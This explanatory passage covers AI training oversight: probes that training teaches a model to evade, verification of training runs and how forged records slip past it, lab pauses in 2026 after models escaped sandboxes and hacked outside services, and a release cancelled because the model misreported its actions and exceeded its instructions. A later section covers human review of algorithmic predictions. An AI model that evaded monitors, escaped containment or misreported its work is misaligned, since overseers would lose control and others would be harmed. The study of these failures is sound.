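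In the experiment, Fel and colleagues trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to give fewer harmful answers. A probe can enter such training in two ways, which they separate in the gradient of the penalty. In simplified form, with $\rho(z)$ for the cost that the probe assigns and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model writes a text, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{text})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho(z)\big]$$

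The term with $\log\pi_\theta$ makes texts with a high penalty less likely. The other term changes the activations behind a text the model has already written, so that the same text gets a lower penalty. Developers can leave out this second term by using the probe's score only as a reward.

With both parts in place, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers kept refitting the probe they trained against. A new probe, fitted to the changed model, had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, so the model still contained the information about harmfulness, but the old probe could no longer detect it reliably. After 400 updates on one of the models, the old probe's AUROC was 0.30. When the researchers used the same probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

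These figures come from a single run per setting, but the arithmetic task with the forbidden file gave the same pattern over three runs. There, letting the gradient through the probe cut its accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, while a refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98. (The training did what it was meant to do in both cases. The models gave fewer harmful answers and mostly stopped opening the file.)

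When a team uses a probe's gradient to train a model, a falling probe score may mean that the model has become less harmful or that the probe has stopped working, and the team can't tell which from the score alone. A team that wants to keep using a monitor should keep the monitor's gradient out of training and hold back at least one other detector entirely. It should also refit the probe at intervals, which requires someone to label new examples as harmful or harmless. An outside inspector who uses a probe fitted a month earlier might see low scores even if the model is still harmful.

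Using the score only as a reward preserves the probe, but training still pushes the model towards answers that the probe scores well. At the chosen checkpoints, a reward from a frozen copy of the original model nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained through the probe. After much longer training, the models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received excellent scores.

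### Checking someone else's training run

Everything described so far requires access to the training run. A regulator or a rival laboratory may receive only the finished model and an account of how it was trained. Training the model again does not settle whether the account is true, because two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters.

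Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, propose a way to check that a model was trained as declared. The scientist posts a blueprint of the data, model and procedure, then trains the model accordingly. The scientist records summary statistics of the gradient for every batch and checkpoints for every stretch of 50 steps. A public ledger would prevent anyone from altering the checkpoints later. The verifier does a reference run under the same blueprint, compares its statistics with the scientist's, and re-runs ten randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results match the recorded checkpoints. Honest training over such a short stretch is reproducible apart from small rounding differences.

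One of the statistics shows what gradients can reveal. Let $\bar g$ be the mean of the gradient's entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The effective signal is

$$\frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2+\sigma^2}$$

The denominator is the average squared entry. If a saboteur flips the sign of a random share $s$ of the entries, the squares stay the same but the mean shrinks to about $(1-2s)\bar g$, so the effective signal is multiplied by about $(1-2s)^2$. Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. The verifier rejects any run whose signal is below 40% of the reference run's, so this check caught all the heavier tampering but missed most of the 10% cases.

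Statistical checks can barely distinguish faked records from honest ones. In one attack, the scientist trains for only part of the run and fills in the rest by copying earlier statistics with a little noise. The best statistical detector ranked a fake run above an honest one with a probability of at most 0.56 (its AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. Only re-running random stretches of the training helps. If a share $s$ of the run is fake, the chance that $k$ random stretches all miss the fake part is at most $(1-s)^k$, which is 35% when 10% is fake and ten stretches are checked. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs went undetected. Checking 29 stretches would lower the theoretical limit below 5%. The full procedure caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted labels. It wrongly rejected no honest runs for two of the three types of model and 4.4% for the third.

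A scientist who altered only one stretch, for example to plant a hidden backdoor, would have been caught 1.5% to 12% of the time. The published procedure also does not check that the stretches join into one run ending in the submitted model, though Nguyen and colleagues explain how to add this check. They did not build the ledger or test the procedure against forgers who design their records to pass when re-run.

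The computation required is the larger obstacle to using this verification method on the models that worry regulators most. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. That is practical for the networks in the experiments, which had at most 500,000 parameters and trained in seconds. For OPT-175B, it would have required another 992 GPUs for a couple of months.

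SciCheck checks whether a training run followed its blueprint, not whether the blueprint is sound. If the benefits agency names its old investigation results as the labels, including those from the district it over-searched, and then trains the model exactly as planned, the verifier should accept the run.

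## Who decides whether a training run may continue?

Most decisions to stop or rewind a training run are engineering decisions. A bad restart of K2-Horizon wasted computer time but harmed nobody, and the benefits agency's half-trained ranking model affects no claimants.

Training can do harm directly if the model acts while it learns. In reinforcement learning for agents, a language model attempts tasks by running code and using other software, normally in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. Outsiders therefore also have a stake in whether a run may continue. Overseeing a run requires settling who sees the evidence, which findings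 justify a halt, who has the authority to order one, and who judges when training can resume.

### Thresholds and testing intervals

Developers first answered these questions in safety frameworks, documents in which they commit in advance to tests and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three frameworks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that they included conditions for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient. The developers planned to test for dangerous abilities during training as well as before and after release.

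OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required these tests at least every time the effective computation used in training doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. ("Effective" computation includes gains from better training methods.) The framework set one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. The blogger thezvi welcomed this separation in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. It is sensible because a model may be too dangerous to release but still safe enough to study.

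The testing interval matters because a dangerous ability may appear between two tests. Suppose a developer tests whenever computation has grown by a factor of $k$, and an ability emerges while computation grows by a factor of $m$. The number of tests that fall within that stretch is at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log m}{\log k} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged over a fivefold increase. It infers that something could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling puts at least one test inside a threefold stretch, since $\log 3/\log 2\approx 1.58$, but testing at every fourfold increase might put none there. The assessment therefore preferred OpenAI's interval to Anthropic's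 longer one, if OpenAI could keep to it.

Late in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds on other tests together with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

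$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\,\text{average of }-\log p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every such token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Before a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

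OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Many of those gains come from reinforcement learning, so a threshold on perplexity alone could miss the kind of training that caused the trouble in 2026. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

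The companies have mostly kept authority over these decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of 2025 policies, describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. Google DeepMind's internal safety councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors.

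Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But if every developer adopted it, none would be bound to pause in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic could still pause without a pledge, and it did so that summer.

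### The pauses of 2026

The first halt that OpenAI described that summer was narrow. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. The restart condition was fairly clear, because the new tests covered the behaviour that had caused the halt.

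The August pause was much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two triggers, the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's framework. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

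The restart conditions differed in precision. A workload involving Astra could resume once it met the strictest security requirements, which engineers can check item by item. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs but did not specify how much. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The August announcement attributes every decision to "we" and does not name the person or committee that ordered the pause or would end it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defined the Critical threshold.

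In September a research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Published dates for this incident conflict. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days after the pause began. They resumed on 1 October, so the pause would have begun on 20 September.

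The incident and the start of the pause almost certainly both happened on 20 September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person started to review the alert three minutes later. If the incident had happened on 2 September, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing, which is hard to reconcile with such a fast response.

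Before the restart, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed them and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying no such route exists. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October.

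Outside confirmation was still incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

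Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's pause affected selected training environments, whereas OpenAI's September halt covered its most capable models generally. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but described that decision as independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom.

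These halts differ from a decision not to release a finished model. In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more inclined to exceed its instructions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes reporting that this model was not among those whose training OpenAI had paused, and that the company hoped to train more models from the same base. The model was therefore unfit for release, but its base was still acceptable for further training, much as the two thresholds of 2023 had allowed.

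### OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September

Eight days into the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal for making these decisions routine. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this standard "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that its documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

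The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. A case built on them might be that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, that the sandbox would probably stop an attempt, and that a monitor would catch an escape in time. Suppose the chances of failure are 10%, 5% and 10%. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three would be $0.1\times0.05\times0.1=0.0005$, or 1 in 2,000. But a model able to escape a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor. If the monitor misses half of all escapes by such a model, the chance rises to 1 in 400. The case therefore has to account for how the failures are connected, as well as how likely each is.

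For alignment, the guidelines recommend that people and AI agents review the training tasks and repair those that a model could exploit for reward. Developers should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If training rewards harmless-looking reasoning, the reasoning may stop revealing what the model is doing, a problem similar to the one Fel and colleagues found with probes.

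To keep agents contained, developers should repeatedly test the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure with checkpoints from frontier runs. They should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can rely on those records later.

The monitoring system should have high recall, meaning that it flags a large share of real incidents, but this usually produces many false alarms. Suppose a run has 100,000 episodes a day and 10 contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad episodes and 0.5% of the others raises 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. The setup that OpenAI described in August reduces this burden by working in stages. Detectors that need little computation read the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20%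 to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

The September guidelines also change what happens if nobody acts. In August, OpenAI expected the teams on call to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Those teams were a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, because training continued until somebody stopped it. Under the September guidelines, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This helps if the engineer on call is asleep, but acknowledging an alert is easier than showing that it is false. The automatic pause would be most useful combined with the August rule, so that acknowledging an alert would not be enough to keep a run going indefinitely.

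*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the operational part. After the training team has written its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If a new problem may invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

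Three vetoes are safer than one only if the people holding them can notice different mistakes. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all relied on the same misleading test result, they would all miss it closer to 50% of the time. The dissent report may therefore be the more important safeguard, as long as its writer can examine the underlying evidence. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management.

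The third part covers investigations of serious misalignment incidents. Researchers should look for causes by removing one element of training to see whether the behaviour persists (ablation), or by letting the model act again to see how often the behaviour recurs (resampling). Employees should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings and planned improvements after the investigation.

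IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should also be able to trace where else they used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or grade other models. Halting the larger model suspected of passing its sycophancy on to OLMo 3, for example, would not have made OLMo 3 less sycophantic. Thezvi identifies a gap in the definition of an incident. He wants an attempt to count even when a safeguard prevents it or the model strategically abandons it. Otherwise a company would learn about its models' intentions mainly from the attempts that its sandboxes failed to stop.

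### The objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. They list the hazards, reduce each one through design where possible, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

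This method's record in other industries gives little reason to trust AI safety cases that leave out most of it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also criticise a proposal for separate "pretraining safety cases", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at others.

A developer could reply that the new guidelines address part of this objection by moving the safety case earlier, into training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already called for developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A developer could add that aircraft engineers work with established standards and well-understood components, while a language model can develop new abilities during training. No one can then list every hazard at the start, and a case that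 the developer revises at each stage may be the best available.

This reply is persuasive about the uncertainty but less so about the division into stages. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and exclude internal and external deployment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers models it has deployed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to external release. These reviews connect the stages, but they form a safety case in the older sense only if each one addresses the risks left unresolved by the one before. For example, a decision to include dangerous biological texts in pretraining should appear in the case for reinforcement learning, along with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

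Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They respond that a proper safety case helps organise evidence about risks as development proceeds. Whether it does so in practice depends largely on whether the people writing it can conclude that the run should stop.

### Judging one's own case

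The developer has a financial interest in whether a run continues. Suppose that stopping a run would cost it $50 million, and that continuing has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the run should stop. But if the developer would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss from continuing is $20 million, which is less than the cost of stopping. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 affected organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Thezvi would accept some expected damage from experiments if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but regards potentially unbounded damage as a very different matter.

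OpenAI's conduct is evidence that this conflict does not always decide the outcome. It paused twice in two months and cancelled a release, and according to InfoCom, it said the later pause hurt it competitively. But these decisions followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weaker evidence of how the company would treat an ambiguous warning that nobody outside it knew about.

Leaving the initial halt to the developer makes sense because the developer can act quickly. In September a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes of the breach, and no regulator could have assembled the evidence that quickly. A mistaken halt is also usually easier to reverse than an attack on another company. But by the time of a restart, the immediate danger has passed and someone else has time to examine the evidence. The developer's interest in continuing is also strongest then, since every further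 day of the pause costs money. Yet the October restart relied on tests that OpenAI ran on its own repairs.

OpenAI's later arrangements only partly change this. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, but does not say when either must do so. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, outside assessors began work under agreements signed in November, and OpenAI describes their assessments as "complementing our safety cases". The guidelines give auditors access to check the case but reserve the vetoes for senior company leaders.

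Better internal procedures cannot remove the problem of competition. A chief scientist considering a veto knows that rivals may continue training under weaker rules, and OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman's shared thresholds would reduce this disadvantage if all the major developers followed them. But InfoCom notes that their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

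## Does a person who reviews each prediction improve the decisions?

A person who checks a model's predictions one at a time can correct its errors, but she can also overturn predictions that were right. Suppose the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the reviewer catches a share $h$ of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share $f$ of the correct outputs. If there are only two possible answers, every override either repairs an error or creates one, so review reduces the number of errors only if

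$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f$$

In 10,000 cases with $e=5\%$, $h=40\%$ and $f=3\%$, the model makes 500 errors, and the reviewer corrects 200 of them. She also overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which creates 285 new errors, so the total rises from 500 to 585. With the same $e$ and $h$, the total would stay at 500 if $f$ were $0.05\times0.4/0.95$, or about 2.1%.

Review gets harder as models improve. If the model errs in 20% of cases, a reviewer's overrides reduce errors only if she is more than four times as likely to override an error as a correct output. At an error rate of 5%, she has to be more than 19 times as likely, and at 1%, more than 99 times. If a hospital buys better software and keeps the same reviewers, overrides that used to help could start to do harm.

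Errors also differ in how bad they are. If each correction prevents twice as much harm as each mistaken override causes, the 200 corrections are worth more than the 285 mistakes. (At five minutes a case, they also take more than 800 hours of work.)

A reviewer can also reduce the number of errors without any skill. Of the 5,000 claims that the benefits agency's model selects for investigation, 3,500 contain no overpayment. If a caseworker cancels 40% of the investigations at random, she drops 1,400 pointless ones and 600 useful ones, so the wrong decisions among these claims fall from 3,500 to 2,700. The agency could instead have raised the model's cut-off to investigate 2,000 fewer claims, and it would probably have lost fewer useful investigations. Measuring whether a reviewer adds anything therefore requires comparing her with the model at the same number of investigations.

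### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, lowers $h$. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for instance by ordering a biopsy of a harmless spot. According to the research the paper reviews, complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a system, while having to answer to others for the decision reduces the bias.

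People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, and it raises $f$. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best predictor is often wrong and each mistake gives people a reason to abandon it.

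Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore not help. A more sceptical reviewer probably overrides more errors but also more correct outputs, so $h$ and $f$ both rise. Review works only if the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs.

### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can test this most directly in experiments, where they know the right answers. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how risky criminal defendants were, and showed some of the workers an algorithm's score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the findings of this research as discouraging. People who see a machine's predictions may improve, but they still do worse than the machine alone, and they may use the predictions in ways that widen racial disparities.

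Five years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) published the largest synthesis of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

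People with AI help did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g=-0.23$). Many studies report only the comparison with people alone, which is the relevant one for deciding whether a doctor should use the software. Deciding whether to add a reviewer to a model requires a comparison with the model alone.

Whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone depends heavily on which one is better at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and therefore outperformed the AI by more. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

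Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiment, which used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In 100 hotel reviews, participants made four more correct answers wrong than they made wrong answers correct. In 100 bird images, participants corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. The AI made 27 errors per 100 images, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those 27, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on their own opinion. People who can barely identify a fake review (guessing would be right about 50% of the time if half were fake) have little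 basis for deciding when the AI is wrong about one.

These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$). In the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone ($g=-0.35$).

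The losses look somewhat larger than in 2024, as expected if better models are harder to improve on, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, and the results vary widely between experiments. Still, the two syntheses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

### When the recommendations discriminate

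Discrimination is hard for a reviewer to correct because, as with the lone parents at the benefits agency, it may not be visible in a single file. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discrimination anyway. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that graded people as job or loan applicants. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left out both attributes.

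In 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either on their own or with grades from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those who received the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but nationality bias did not decrease. The generic model led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

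The professionals often overrode the models, so blind obedience does not explain this result. Even when a model graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode recommendations partly to suit their own preferences. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. An organisation could therefore be wrong to treat a high override rate as proof of effective oversight, because overrides correct discrimination only if people use them for that purpose.

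Participants in a US hiring experiment agreed with the AI much more closely. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose between equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they selected white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, they selected the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

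The applicants' equal qualifications may account for much of the difference. If two candidates are equally good, choosing the one the AI prefers is reasonable, and nothing about the pair suggests an error. The pattern becomes a problem only over many choices. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had more grounds to disagree with the AI.

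### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experiments like these are good evidence that a recommendation changes people's choices, because the researchers decide at random who sees it. They are weaker evidence about how well professionals review predictions at work.

The most important limitation of these experiments is that participants usually have no information beyond what the model uses. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately restricted their models to the attributes that the professionals would see. This made the comparison cleaner, but it removed the main reason for having a reviewer. In interviews afterwards, participants said they added value by assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them almost no chance to do.

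Models in laboratory studies also tend to make many mistakes. A participant who reviews 100 bird images encounters 27 errors, while a reviewer at work might encounter five, or one, in 100 cases. People may become less attentive when errors are rare. If so, a laboratory estimate of $h$ would be too high.

Results may also depend on who takes part and whether the decisions are real. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. And someone who decides whether to investigate an imaginary report of child abuse may behave differently when the report is real. De-Arteaga and colleagues give this as a reason to study decisions in the field, though it is often hard to establish there what the right decision would have been.

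### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Bail decisions show how researchers can deal with that difficulty. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. The law directed the judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court appearance or a new arrest before the case ended. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

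A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more misconduct, even if her predictions are good. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 83 were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and more lenient judges had released similar defendants with similar scores. Angelova and colleagues used the outcomes under stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone below a given score.

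On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of its average level. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and they had about as much experience. They used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone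 else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

New arrests are a proxy label, since they depend on where the police patrol as well as on what defendants do, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court appearances. A more serious limitation is that the judges generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might have more useful information and make better decisions.

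### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe how experienced workers treated scores that were actually wrong. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. The tool labeled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

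The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some of its inputs incorrectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen, using 11,802 reports where the screeners had a choice. The screeners had noticed risks that the displayed score understated. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

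The investigations gave some independent support to these decisions. In that score range, more than half of the investigations of reports whose displayed score had been too low led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

The evidence on scores that were too high is less impressive. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but if those figures were $h$ and $f$ in the break-even calculation, this would hardly be enough to improve on a tool that is right 95% of the time.

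They aren't quite $h$ and $f$, because the recalculated score is only the model's prediction from corrected inputs. A screener might have had good reason not to investigate a high-risk report, such as a recent investigation of the same family. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that the screeners detected errors, but not that the screeners made better decisions overall than the tool would have. Angelova and colleagues measured the overall effect of overrides, including the mistaken ones. The two studies are compatible, because a workforce that catches many of a model's errors could still make decisions worse overall through mistaken overrides.

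### When a reviewer has something to add

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success mainly to their access to the original records, which often contained the correct information when the tool had it wrong. The screeners could also hear the call. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

Information that a model lacks also appears to matter for radiologists. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, as summarised by Angelova and colleagues, professional radiologists who saw algorithmic predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also received context about the case.

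But extra information helps only people who can tell which parts matter. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Presumably the managers had met the applicants and learned things that misled them.

A reviewer also needs the right motives. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (2025) that effective oversight depends on access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control and "fitting intentions". Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer with those priorities might recognise a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it.

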